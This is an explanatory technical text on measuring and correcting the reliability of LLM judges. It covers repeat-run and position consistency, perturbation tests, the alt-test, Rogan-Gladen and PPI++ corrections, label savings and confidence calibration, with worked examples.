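A judge's consistency across repeat runs depends heavily on the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) collected ten scores for each answer at a temperature of 0.7, and at least one score in five differed from the judge's most frequent one. At a temperature of 0, the judges that Norman and colleagues ran repeatedly had an average alpha of 0.94 between runs on MT-Bench and 0.91 on JudgeBench. The tester has to switch off caching for this test, or the system may return the stored verdict.

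A judge can be very consistent and still be bad. If it always chose the first answer, it would be perfectly consistent, but its choices would not depend on what the answers said. Qwen 3 8B had the highest consistency on MT-Bench, with an alpha of 0.992, but it chose the answer in its favoured position about 69% of the time, when it should have done so half the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an alpha of 0.988 and did so about 62% of the time.

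Swapping the order of two answers changed 10% of verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, averaged over 17 judges. The rates were 8% on MT-Bench and 25% on JudgeBench for Llama 3.3 70B, and 4% and 2% for Claude Opus 4.6. Newer judges are not always better than this average. Yang and colleagues found that MiniMax M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts on a test with deliberately misleading answers.

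Close comparisons are much harder. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected six answers to each of 650 questions and had judges compare every pair of answers in both orders. When the answers came from six models of very different strengths, the most consistent judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, contradicted itself on 7% of pairs. When all six came from one model, the rate was 25%. If every pair has one right verdict, at least one of two contradictory verdicts must be wrong, so a 25% rate means that at least 12.5% of the verdicts are errors. The error rate may be much higher, since a judge can also be wrong in both orders. Having the judge write its criteria once for each question and reuse them for every pair cut the contradictions by 16%.

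Feng and colleagues also report that people were inconsistent on 14.5% of the easier pairs and 33.2% of the harder ones, more often than the best judges. But different people judged the two orders of each pair, so the human figures include ordinary disagreement between individuals and don't show how often one person would change a verdict after a swap.

**Harmless changes.** The Judge Reliability Harness, an open-source tool from the research organisation RAND, automates this kind of test. A language model rewrites each answer, for instance by adding blank lines, rewording it or making it longer. It also writes versions that should get the opposite label, to check that the judge's label changes when the content does. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) reports results for GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. The table shows how often, on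 average, the four judges gave the expected label for student essays scored from 1 to 6 and for two sets of pass-or-fail safety questions.

| Change to the answer | Essays | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (repeat run) | 38% | 68% | 83% |
| Layout (average of three changes) | 43% | 56% | 78% |
| Paraphrase | 60% | 72% | 58% |
| Longer version | 43% | 77% | 65% |
| Rewritten to deserve the opposite label | – | 63% | 50% |

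Dev and colleagues conclude that changes in layout generally do more damage than paraphrasing. The essays are weak evidence for this, because the judges did no better on unchanged essays than on reformatted ones. Low scores there mostly reflect how hard it is to match an exact grade. On HarmBench, changing the layout did lower scores by 12 points compared with a repeat run. These figures are all rough because each test used only about 10 to 16 items. The bottom row is more worrying than the layout results, because the judges recognised only half of the FORTRESS answers that had been rewritten to deserve the opposite label.

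Small samples also make it hard to compare judges. In a test on records of agents' actions, Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11 of 16 planted violations and the other three judges caught 14 each. The 95% confidence interval for 11 out of 16 runs from 44% to 86%, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

A tester can measure the effect of a change more clearly by comparing the judge's verdicts on the changed answers with its verdicts on the originals, then subtracting the rate at which verdicts change when the judge evaluates the same answer again. If reformatting changes 12% of verdicts and repetition changes 7%, the layout accounts for roughly 5 percentage points.

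### Whose labels count

These checks assume that the human labels are worth matching. SummEval allows a test of that assumption because three experts and five crowdworkers scored the same 1,600 summaries on the same four qualities. Narayanan had Qwen2.5 32B score them too. This judge looked fairly good against the experts' scores, with correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 depending on the quality, but useless against the crowdworkers' scores, with correlations of 0.03 to 0.07.

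A better judge would not have closed this gap. Replacing a 0.5-billion-parameter judge with the 32-billion-parameter one raised the average correlation with the experts from 0.13 to 0.55, but the correlation with the crowdworkers stayed near zero. The experts' scores predicted the crowdworkers' scores no better than the judge's did.

The usual check on labels, whether the labellers agree with each other, would not have caught the problem. One crowdworker's scores correlated with the average of the other four at about 0.62, but this agreement mostly reflected the news article being summarized. Differences between the 16 systems that wrote the summaries explained about 1% of the variation in the crowdworkers' scores, no more than chance, compared with 18% to 34% for the experts. Labels like the crowdworkers' can't help rank the systems, however consistent they are. A tester can measure how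 much of the variation comes from the system in any labelled sample that covers several judged models.

This does not prove that the experts were right. Unlike the crowdworkers, they had seen each other's scores before their final round, so the groups differed in procedure as well as expertise. The result also comes from one dataset and one family of judges. Still, an agreement figure means little without a description of the people who gave the human scores.

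### Items with more than one reasonable verdict

Labellers sometimes disagree because a question has no single right answer. Whether a comment is toxic may depend on who reads it, and a labeller who has to answer yes or no will pick one even if both seem reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, show that forcing a single answer can lead a tester to choose the wrong judge.

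Suppose 10 of 100 comments could reasonably be called either toxic or not toxic, and people forced to choose call all 10 "not toxic". Judge X is right about the 90 clear comments but calls the other 10 "toxic", so it agrees with the human labels 90% of the time. Judge Y matches the labels on those 10 but gets 8 of the clear comments wrong, so it agrees 92% of the time. A tester who chose by agreement would pick Y, even though only Y gave unreasonable verdicts. Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial models as judges of toxicity. The model chosen by a common validation method performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed for several reasonable verdicts.

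The remedy is to let labellers mark every verdict they consider reasonable, or to add an option such as "could be either". If the labels already exist, the tester can at least report the judge's results separately for items where the labellers all agreed and items where they disagreed.

Disagreement among labellers also limits the kappa that any judge can reach, so a judge's kappa needs to be compared with a human one. Yang and colleagues compared judges with a group of human labellers, and each labeller with the rest of the group. On one dataset, the best judge had a kappa of 0.753, well below the labellers' 0.920. On another, the best judge's kappa was only 0.620, but the labellers' was 0.562, so the judge agreed with the group at least as well as a person did.

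### Whether a judge can replace a labeller

Calderon and colleagues turn this comparison into a formal test, the alt-test. It leaves out one labeller at a time. For each item, it then checks whether the judge or the omitted labeller agrees with more of the remaining labellers, counting a tie as a win for both.

Suppose that on 100 items the judge matches the others better on 15, the person does on 20, and they tie on 65. The judge is then at least as good as the person on 80% of items, and the person is at least as good as the judge on 85%. The judge is 5 points behind, but it is also much cheaper, so the test gives it an allowance. Calderon and colleagues suggest 20 points when the labellers are experts, 15 for trained workers and 10 for crowdworkers. The test statistic is:

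t = (0.05 − allowance) / standard error

With a standard error of 0.059, t is −2.5 for an allowance of 20 points. The tester can be confident that the judge is less than 20 points behind, so the judge counts as beating this labeller. With an allowance of 10 points, t is −0.8 and the judge does not beat the labeller. The judge passes the alt-test if it beats at least half of the labellers after a correction for multiple tests.

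Whether a judge passes therefore often depends on the allowance. When Calderon and colleagues varied it for four models from 2024, almost all judges failed with an allowance below 5 points and almost all passed with one above 30. With the suggested values, on nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with at least one prompt. Between 50 and 100 items were usually enough for the test, or 100 to 150 with the 10-point allowance.

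The alt-test needs the same people to label many of the same items, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. The test repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's verdict, and measures how much disagreement among the three changes. The judge passes if the data show that disagreement grows by less than 10%. About 100 items are often enough here too.

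Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. The number rose to 95 when each judge used its best prompt, but that figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same labels to choose the prompts and test them. The task mattered more than the model. Every judge passed the test for sentiment in restaurant reviews, and none passed for persuasiveness or loneliness.

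One dataset of photographs had known correct labels, so the test results could be compared with actual accuracy. Of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, 8 passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

When people barely agree with each other, even random labels can pass these tests, so Omar and colleagues advise against using theirs when human agreement is below 0.2. A judge can also match the labellers as a group but not some of the people in it. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when compared with all labellers, but three of them failed when compared with only the Latinx labellers. No test of this kind can detect mistakes that the judge shares with the labellers, such as a preference for confident but wrong answers.

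A pass also doesn't show that the judge is independent of the models it grades. The judge in the running example is right 83% of the time, so it could well pass on the pooled answers if a typical labeller is right 80% of the time. Yet its scores put A six points ahead of an equally good model. The tester can detect this by measuring the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for each judged model, and needs the same figures to correct the reported scores.

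## Correcting the score the judge reports

A tester who knows how often the judge passes correct answers and fails wrong ones can use simple algebra to estimate the judged model's true accuracy from the judge's pass rate. This correction is necessary even when the judge is good. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that when a judge agrees with the labels on a share r of answers, its pass rate can be wrong by as much as 1 − r in either direction. At 95% agreement, two models may have to be more than 10 points apart before their pass rates are certain to rank them correctly.

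### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Let θ be the judged model's true accuracy. A share θ of its answers is correct, and the judge passes a fraction of those equal to its sensitivity. The other 1 − θ are wrong, and the judge passes a fraction of those equal to 1 − specificity. Together:

pass rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

With Youden's J, this becomes pass rate = (1 − specificity) + J × θ, and solving for θ gives the correction:

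θ = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / J

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It subtracts the pass rate a model would get if all its answers were wrong, then divides the result by J. In the running example, the judge passes 62% of model B's answers, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. The corrected score is (0.62 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.70 = 60%, which is B's true accuracy.

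With B's error rates, the uncorrected score equals a model's true accuracy only if the model answers two thirds of the questions correctly.

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. The judge graded 1,000 answers, and they had labels for another 200. The usual 95% confidence interval around the raw pass rate almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few accuracy values where the judge's two kinds of mistake cancelled out. An interval around the corrected score contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time.

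The formula also works for pairwise comparisons, where θ is the share of comparisons in which people would prefer the model's answer. For scores on a scale, the correction needs a table showing, for each score an answer can deserve, how often the judge gives each possible score. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that reviewed 1,000 papers and avoided extreme grades. It gave "weak accept" to 312 papers when 250 deserved it, and the correction lowered the count to 265. Each extra grade needs its own error rates, though, so the number of labels needed grows quickly.

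The correction sometimes gives an impossible number. If the judge passed only 15% of a model's answers, B's error rates would imply an accuracy of −7%. A small negative result can occur by chance, but a large one means that the error rates don't apply to that model's answers.

### How uncertain the corrected score is

The correction relies on three estimates (the pass rate, the specificity and the sensitivity), and an error in any of them carries over to the result. If the pass rate is off by one point, the corrected score is off by 1/J points. An error of one point in the specificity moves it by (1 − θ)/J points, and an error of one point in the sensitivity moves it by θ/J points the other way. Squaring these factors and multiplying each by the variance of its estimate gives the formula that Lee and colleagues use:

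variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²

In this formula, p is the pass rate on n answers, q₀ is the specificity measured on m₀ wrong answers, and q₁ is the sensitivity measured on m₁ correct answers.

The term with n reflects the chance involved in which questions were in the test, and it shrinks as questions are added. The term with m₀ reflects uncertainty about how often the judge accepts wrong answers, which matters less for a model that is seldom wrong. The term with m₁ reflects uncertainty about how often the judge rejects correct answers. Dividing by J² magnifies all three terms, making the margin of error about 1.4 times as wide when J is 0.70, 1.8 times at 0.55 and ten times at 0.10.

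Suppose the tester labels 100 correct and 100 wrong answers from each of models A and B, then corrects each model's pass rate using the judge's error rates on that model's answers. Both corrected pass rates are 60%.

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pass rate | 68% | 62% |
| Corrected score | 60% | 60% |
| Variance from the pass rate (1,000 answers) | 24% | 29% |
| Variance from the specificity (100 wrong answers) | 40% | 31% |
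| Variance from the sensitivity (100 correct answers) | 36% | 40% |
| 95% margin of error | ±11 points | ±8 points |

The correction removes the false lead, but the margin of error on the difference between the models is about 13 points. Judging a million more of A's answers would only reduce A's margin of error from 10.7 to 9.3 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the labels.

For small labelled samples, Lee and colleagues add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts behind each error rate before calculating the interval. This prevents a judge that made no mistakes on 20 answers from counting as perfect. They tried the method on win rates from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the human votes as labels. It reduced the bias for all six models. The 95% intervals were wide, at roughly ±9 to ±13 points, and contained the true win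 rate 95% to 99% of the time.

Splitting the labels evenly between correct and wrong answers is close to ideal for A and B. If the model is right 90% of the time and the judge has A's error rates, about 85% of the labels should go to correct answers, because the judge's specificity then affects few answers. The tester can't know which answers are correct before labelling them, so they usually have to label extra answers to reach a chosen split.

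### When the judge makes the estimate worse

A tester who ignored the judge and labelled a random sample of 200 of A's answers would estimate A's accuracy to within 6.8 points. The Rogan-Gladen correction, which used 200 labels and 1,000 of the judge's verdicts, estimated it only to within 10.7 points.

Judges are often too inaccurate for the correction to beat the same number of human labels used alone. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) has to be above 0.71 for the correction to do better, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena and found none good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

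Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, had eight models judge one another on two multiple-choice benchmarks. They compared how many labels were needed to reach the same precision by correcting the judge's score and by labelling answers directly. The correction needed fewer labels in only 6 of the 56 pairings of judge and judged model on MMLU-Pro, and in none on MMMU-Pro, which adds images. In the best pairing, GPT-5.5 judging Llama 3.1 8B, direct labelling needed 1.45 times as many labels as the correction. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet correcting its verdicts would take four times as many labels as checking the answers directly. These figures favour the judge, because they leave out the cost of running it and the extra labelling needed to find enough wrong answers.

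The Rogan-Gladen formula does badly here because it uses the labels only to measure the judge's mistakes. In a random sample, the labels also give a direct estimate of how often the model is right, which the formula doesn't use.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, improved the original method by letting the data decide how much weight the judge gets. For one judged model, it works as follows:

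1. People label a random sample of the model's answers. The share they mark as correct is the starting estimate.
2. The judge grades the labelled answers and all the others.
3. The tester subtracts the pass rate on the labelled answers from the pass rate on the others. If the judge passed more of the others, the labelled questions were probably harder than average, so the starting estimate is probably too low.
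4. The tester multiplies this difference by a weight, λ, and adds it to the starting estimate.

estimate = labelled share correct + λ × (pass rate on the other answers − pass rate on the labelled answers)

Suppose people label 200 of A's 1,000 answers and mark 114 (57%) as correct. The judge passes 128 of those 200 (64%) and 552 of the other 800 (69%). With a λ of 0.49, the estimate is 57 + 0.49 × (69 − 64) = 59.4%.

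The judge's leniency towards A does no harm because it raises both pass rates equally. On average, the two pass rates of a random split are the same, so the adjustment introduces no bias whatever fixed λ the tester picks. The choice affects only the precision. For pass-or-fail verdicts, with m labelled answers and n others, the best weight is:

λ = θ(1 − θ) × J / [p(1 − p) × (1 + m/n)]

Setting λ to 0 leaves the judge out of the estimate, and setting it to 1 gives the original PPI. As the judge becomes useless and J approaches 0, λ also approaches 0, and the estimate approaches the one from the human labels alone. The Rogan-Gladen formula divides by J, so its estimate becomes useless in the same case. The tester has to estimate λ from the labelled sample, which adds some uncertainty when there are few labels.

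The table compares the methods for 200 random labels and 800 further verdicts.

| Method | 95% margin, model A | 95% margin, model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±11.3 points | ±8.3 points |
| Human labels alone | ±6.8 | ±6.8 |
| Original PPI (λ = 1) | ±6.9 | ±6.2 |
| PPI++ (best λ) | ±5.8 | ±5.3 |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that this ranking of the formulas holds in general. In large samples, even the original PPI has smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen. For pass-or-fail verdicts, PPI++ with the best λ has the smallest variance any method can reach with the same data.

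However, PPI++ requires the labelled answers to be a random sample of the ones being scored. Suppose the tester labels 100 correct and 100 wrong answers from model B. Half the labelled answers are then correct by design, and the judge passes 55% of them and 62% of the rest. PPI++ gives about 54% instead of the true 60%. The Rogan-Gladen correction still gives 60%, because the judge's error rates don't depend on how many correct answers are in the sample. Lee and colleagues simulated labelled samples that were easier or harder than the test, and only Rogan-Gladen stayed unbiased among the methods they compared.

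### Borrowing another model's error rates

Reusing the judge's error rates from one model's answers to correct other models' scores is only safe if the judge has the same error rates for all of them, which it often doesn't. Testers are tempted to do this because the Rogan-Gladen correction doesn't need labels from the set of answers being scored.

In the example, the judge fails 80% of B's wrong answers but only 65% of A's. Correcting both models with B's error rates gives:

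A: (0.68 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.70 = 68.6%

B: (0.62 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.70 = 60.0%

The two models are equally good, but A's false lead has grown from 6 points to 8.6. Pooling the labels from both models increases the lead to 9.6 points. The average specificity is then 72.5% and J is 0.625, so A gets 64.8% and B gets 55.2%.

With any shared error rates, the correction simply divides the gap between two pass rates by J. It can never reverse a wrong ranking, only exaggerate it. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the size of the error in A's score when the tester uses B's rates:

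error = [θ × (A's sensitivity − B's sensitivity) − (1 − θ) × (A's specificity − B's specificity)] / B's J

Here θ is A's true accuracy. The error in A's estimate is −0.4 × (−0.15) / 0.70, which makes it 8.6 points too high. PPI++ can't avoid this error by using another model's labels either. Fiedler showed that it needs a λ of 1/J to be unbiased with those labels, which turns it into the Rogan-Gladen formula. Adding (68 − 62) / 0.70 to B's 60% gives the same 68.6% for A.

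Fiedler tested how much this matters by simulating two models that were 5 points apart. When J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, correcting with shared rates gave a more biased comparison than leaving the pass rates uncorrected. Even with a difference of 0.05 in J, the intervals missed the true value too often. PPI++ intervals, computed with labels from each model, contained the true value close to the intended 95% of the time.

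Fiedler then compared two real models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on the 717 biology questions in MMLU-Pro. The judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning without the final answer and judged whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. A random third of the questions served as the labelled sample. Gemma 3 answered 76.6% of the remaining questions correctly and Qwen 71.8%, a true difference of +4.8 points. The table shows the estimates of this difference in points, with 95% intervals for the corrected estimates.

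| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw pass rates | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan-Gladen, each model's own rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, same number of labels as the shared version | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |
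| PPI++, twice as many labels | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) | +13.3 (+8.2 to +18.5) |

Mistral Large passed 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's. The shared correction used Qwen's rate for both models, so it counted many of Gemma 3's correct answers as wrong. Dividing the raw gap of −12.7 by Qwen's J of 0.38 then gave −33. The interval was far from zero, so a reader would have confidently concluded that Gemma 3, the better model, was much worse.

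Using each model's own error rates removed this false confidence, but the intervals were too wide to be useful because Gemma 3's J was only 0.09 with one judge and 0.18 with the other. PPI++ got the direction of the difference right and gave much narrower intervals, but its estimates were about three times the true difference, and three of its four intervals did not contain the true value.

Much of that remaining error seems to come from chance in which questions were labelled. The published error rates imply that Gemma 3 was right on about 81% of the labelled questions and Qwen on about 68%, a gap of nearly 13 points. A good judge's scores would have shown that the labelled questions were unusually easy for Gemma 3, and PPI++ would have adjusted for it. These judges could barely tell Gemma 3's correct answers from its wrong ones, so their scores gave PPI++ little information for that adjustment.

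Fiedler recommends calculating J for each model before using a shared correction, and checking whether the difference is clearly above or below zero. This would have given ample warning on the biology questions, but it's a weak test. With 100 correct and 100 wrong labelled answers from each of A and B, the estimated difference in J would be 0.15 with a margin of error of 0.15, so the check could easily miss a mismatch that adds 8.6 points to A's score. On the maths questions, the difference in J could have been due to chance with either judge. With the shared correction, Gemma 3 still appeared to be 5.7 to 8.9 points behind, when it was really 0.3 points ahead.

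Comparing only J can also hide opposite differences in sensitivity and specificity. On engineering questions, Mistral Large was more lenient with Gemma 3, passing more of its correct answers and more of its wrong ones. These differences partly offset each other in J, and the check did not detect a problem. The shared correction then put Gemma 3 ahead by 20.8 points when the true lead was 1.2. A tester who wants to share error rates should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately, and shouldn't take a failure to find a difference as proof that sharing is safe.

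### How many labels a judge can save

Even with the best correction, a judge saves fewer labels than its low price suggests. Dorner and colleagues measure the saving by how many plain human labels would be as precise as the labels and verdicts together. With unlimited verdicts, each label is worth:

1 / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the verdicts and the labels. In the example, ρ² is 0.33 for A and 0.50 for B, so 200 labels used with the judge give as precise an estimate as 300 labels alone for A and 400 for B. Estimating B's accuracy to within 3 points takes about 1,020 labels without a judge and about 510 with one.

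Their main theorem shows that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 if a judge agrees with the labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model it grades is right. Such a judge can reduce the number of labels needed by at most half.

The limit arises because a very accurate model gives so few wrong answers that even a judge with a small error rate can fail as many correct answers as wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right and the judge's verdicts are also right 90% of the time, so that it makes 100 mistakes. In the best case, the judge fails all 100 wrong answers and its mistakes are 100 correct answers that it also fails. Only half of the failed answers are then wrong, and people still have to find out which ones. In this case ρ² is 0.44, so each human label is worth 1.8 labels without the judge. If the mistakes are split evenly between correct and wrong answers, ρ² drops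 to 0.20 and each label is worth only 1.25.

A better formula won't remove this limit, because Dorner and colleagues proved that no unbiased method is more precise than PPI++ with the best λ when labels are chosen at random and verdicts are pass-or-fail. In their tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, the value of a label stayed below 2, often well below, except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

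The theorem does leave some ways to save more:

- The judge can have an easier task than the model. If it makes only a quarter as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from 2 to 8. The condition concerns the judge's agreement with the labels, not its general ability, so a modest model with a source document or a test to run may qualify.
- The judge can report a probability instead of a bare pass or fail. This raised the value of each label in every comparison that Dorner and colleagues ran with Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, although it stayed below 2 for the stronger Claude 3.5.
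- The tester can choose the answers to label more carefully. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by its stated confidence and labelled a random sample from each group in proportion to its size. With 200 labels, the typical error was 2.5 points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample. Labelling equally many answers from each group raised it to 4.6, because rare confidence levels used up labels that the common ones needed.
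- The tester can accept a little bias. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the model's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but keep the error rates within a range that the labelled sample supports. This cut the mean squared error by up to 9%, or by up to 30% when they also grouped answers by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

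All of these methods treat the human labels as the truth, so the corrected score keeps any mistakes that the labellers share with the judge.

### What a report should state

Fiedler ends with a checklist for published evaluations. Adapted to the methods above, a report should give:

- the raw pass rate and the corrected score, with the name of the correction;
- the number of labelled answers from each judged model, how the tester chose them, and who labelled them;
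- the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J for each judged model, with confidence intervals;
- whether each model's correction uses its own labels, and if not, the evidence that the judge's error rates are the same;
- the estimate from the human labels alone, if the tester drew them at random, so that readers can see what the judge added;
- a confidence interval that covers the uncertainty in the labels as well as in the questions, and says whether it includes variation between repeated runs of the judge;
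- for a comparison, an interval for the difference itself, calculated so that both models' answers to the same question stay together.

If J is low, or differs between the models, the evaluator should make a weaker claim instead of choosing the correction that gives the most convenient result. For models A and B, an honest summary would be: "The judge passed 68% of A's answers and 62% of B's. Its specificity was 65% for A and 80% for B. We estimated the judge's error rates separately for each model, using 100 correct and 100 wrong labelled answers per model. After a Rogan-Gladen correction with those rates, both models score 60%, with a 95% margin of error of 11 points for A and 8 for B. The data do not show which model is better."

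## Testing whether a stated confidence is a probability

When a judge model writes "fail, 90% confident", it generates the "90%" as it generates any other text, by continuing the text before it, without counting how many of its past verdicts were right. The number may still be informative, but a tester can treat it as a probability only after checking that about 90% of the verdicts the judge gives with 90% confidence are right.

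Developers rarely publish such checks. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed the public reports on nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures in any of them. Published figures would be of limited use anyway, because calibration changes with the task.

The tester needs a labelled sample that records the judge's confidence in each verdict and whether the verdict was right. Some prompts instead ask the judge for the probability that the answer is correct. If the judge puts that probability at 10% and marks the answer wrong, its confidence in the verdict is 90%.

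The tester also has to decide what counts as a correct verdict. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) compares a model's confidence with four targets: its own label on a repeat run, its label under a different task design, one person's label, and the majority label of several people. A model can be calibrated against one of these and not the others, and good calibration against a target doesn't show that the target is correct. In the example below, a verdict is correct if it matches a trusted label.

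### Two hundred verdicts

Suppose a judge gives 200 verdicts and uses only three levels of confidence.

| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Right | Share right | Confidence minus share right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 100 | 80 | 80% | +15 points |
| 85% | 60 | 45 | 75% | +10 points |
| 60% | 40 | 26 | 65% | −5 points |
| All (average 85%) | 200 | 151 | 75.5% | +9.5 points |

A reliability diagram plots the share of verdicts that were correct against the judge's stated confidence. If the judge is perfectly calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Here, the points for 95% and 85% fall below it, so the judge is overconfident at those levels, and the point for 60% lies slightly above it. If a judge uses many different numbers, the tester first groups them into bins, such as 80% to 90%.

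Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of verdicts in each bin:

ECE = 0.50 × 0.15 + 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.115

The ECE depends on how the verdicts are binned. With all 200 in one bin, it would be only 0.095, because the underconfidence at 60% would cancel part of the overconfidence elsewhere. Chance differences between the observed shares and the true rates also raise the ECE, so even a perfectly calibrated judge would average about 0.03 on samples like this one. The share of correct verdicts at 95% confidence has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the judge is clearly overconfident there. At 60% the margin is about 15 points, so the apparent underconfidence could easily be due to chance.

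The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right verdict counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A lower score is better. A right verdict at 95% confidence has a squared difference of (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025, and a wrong one has 0.95² = 0.9025. The Brier score over the 200 verdicts is 0.197.

A judge can't improve its expected Brier score by misstating what it believes. If a verdict has a true chance q of being right and the judge states p, then:

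expected Brier score = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The second term is zero only when p equals q. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

The example judge does badly by this measure. If it had reported 75.5% confidence every time, its Brier score would have been 0.755 × 0.245 = 0.185, which is better than 0.197, and its ECE would have been 0. But a constant number wouldn't help the tester decide which verdicts to check. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) also warns against relying on ECE alone.

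The missing quality is discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The example has 151 right verdicts and 49 wrong ones, which make 7,399 pairs. The right verdict has higher confidence in 2,950 pairs and equal confidence in 2,639, and each tie counts as half:

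AUROC = (2,950 + 0.5 × 2,639) / 7,399 = 0.58

This judge scores 0.58, so its confidence does little to separate correct verdicts from wrong ones. A score of 0.5 would mean that its confidence carries no information, and a score of 1 would mean that it always gives correct verdicts higher confidence than wrong ones.

The Brier score combines both qualities. With one bin for each stated level, it splits exactly into three parts:

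Brier score = a(1 − a) + average of (confidence − share right)² − average of (share right − a)²

Here a is the share of all verdicts that are right, and each average is over all the verdicts. The first part, 0.185, is the score for stating the constant number every time. The second, 0.015, is the penalty for poor calibration, and the third, only 0.003, is the credit for discrimination.

### Recalibration

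If the verdicts a judge gives with 95% confidence are right only 80% of the time, the tester can relabel them as 80%. Replacing 95%, 85% and 60% with the observed accuracies of 80%, 75% and 65% removes the calibration penalty and lowers the Brier score from 0.197 to 0.182. This is only slightly better than the 0.185 from giving every verdict the same confidence. AUROC stays at 0.58 because relabelling doesn't change how the verdicts are ranked.

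Recalibration that maps higher numbers to higher numbers can repair calibration, but it can't improve discrimination. Every pair of verdicts keeps its order and every tie stays a tie, so the AUROC doesn't change.

With many confidence levels, the share right at each one is too noisy to copy directly, so testers fit a smoother rule to the labelled sample. The two simplest rules use log-odds, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), and turn the result back into a probability with the logistic function σ:

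temperature scaling: new confidence = σ(logit(p) / T)

Platt scaling: new confidence = σ(a × logit(p) + b)

Temperature scaling has one adjustable number, T, and a value above 1 pulls every confidence towards 50%. Platt scaling has two adjustable numbers, so it can also shift all the confidences up or down. For both methods, the tester picks the values that minimise the log loss, which is the average of −ln(probability given to what happened).

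Isotonic regression finds the best-fitting set of steps that never go down as stated confidence rises, without assuming a particular curve. In the example, the observed shares already rise from 65% to 75% to 80%, so it returns them unchanged. If the judge had been right on 51 of the 60 verdicts with a stated confidence of 85%, that group's observed share would be 85%, higher than the 80% for the group with the next-highest stated confidence. Isotonic regression would then merge the two groups and give both 131/160, or 82%. Merging creates new ties, so it can change the AUROC slightly.

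| Stated | Share right | Temperature (T = 1.94) | Platt (a = 0.30, b = 0.53) | Isotonic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 80% | 82% | 80% | 80% |
| 85% | 75% | 71% | 74% | 75% |
| 60% | 65% | 55% | 66% | 65% |

Temperature scaling makes the 60% group worse, because any temperature that corrects the other groups also moves 60% towards 50%. The table also overstates how well all three methods work, because they were fitted and tested on the same verdicts. A fair test needs verdicts that were not used for fitting.

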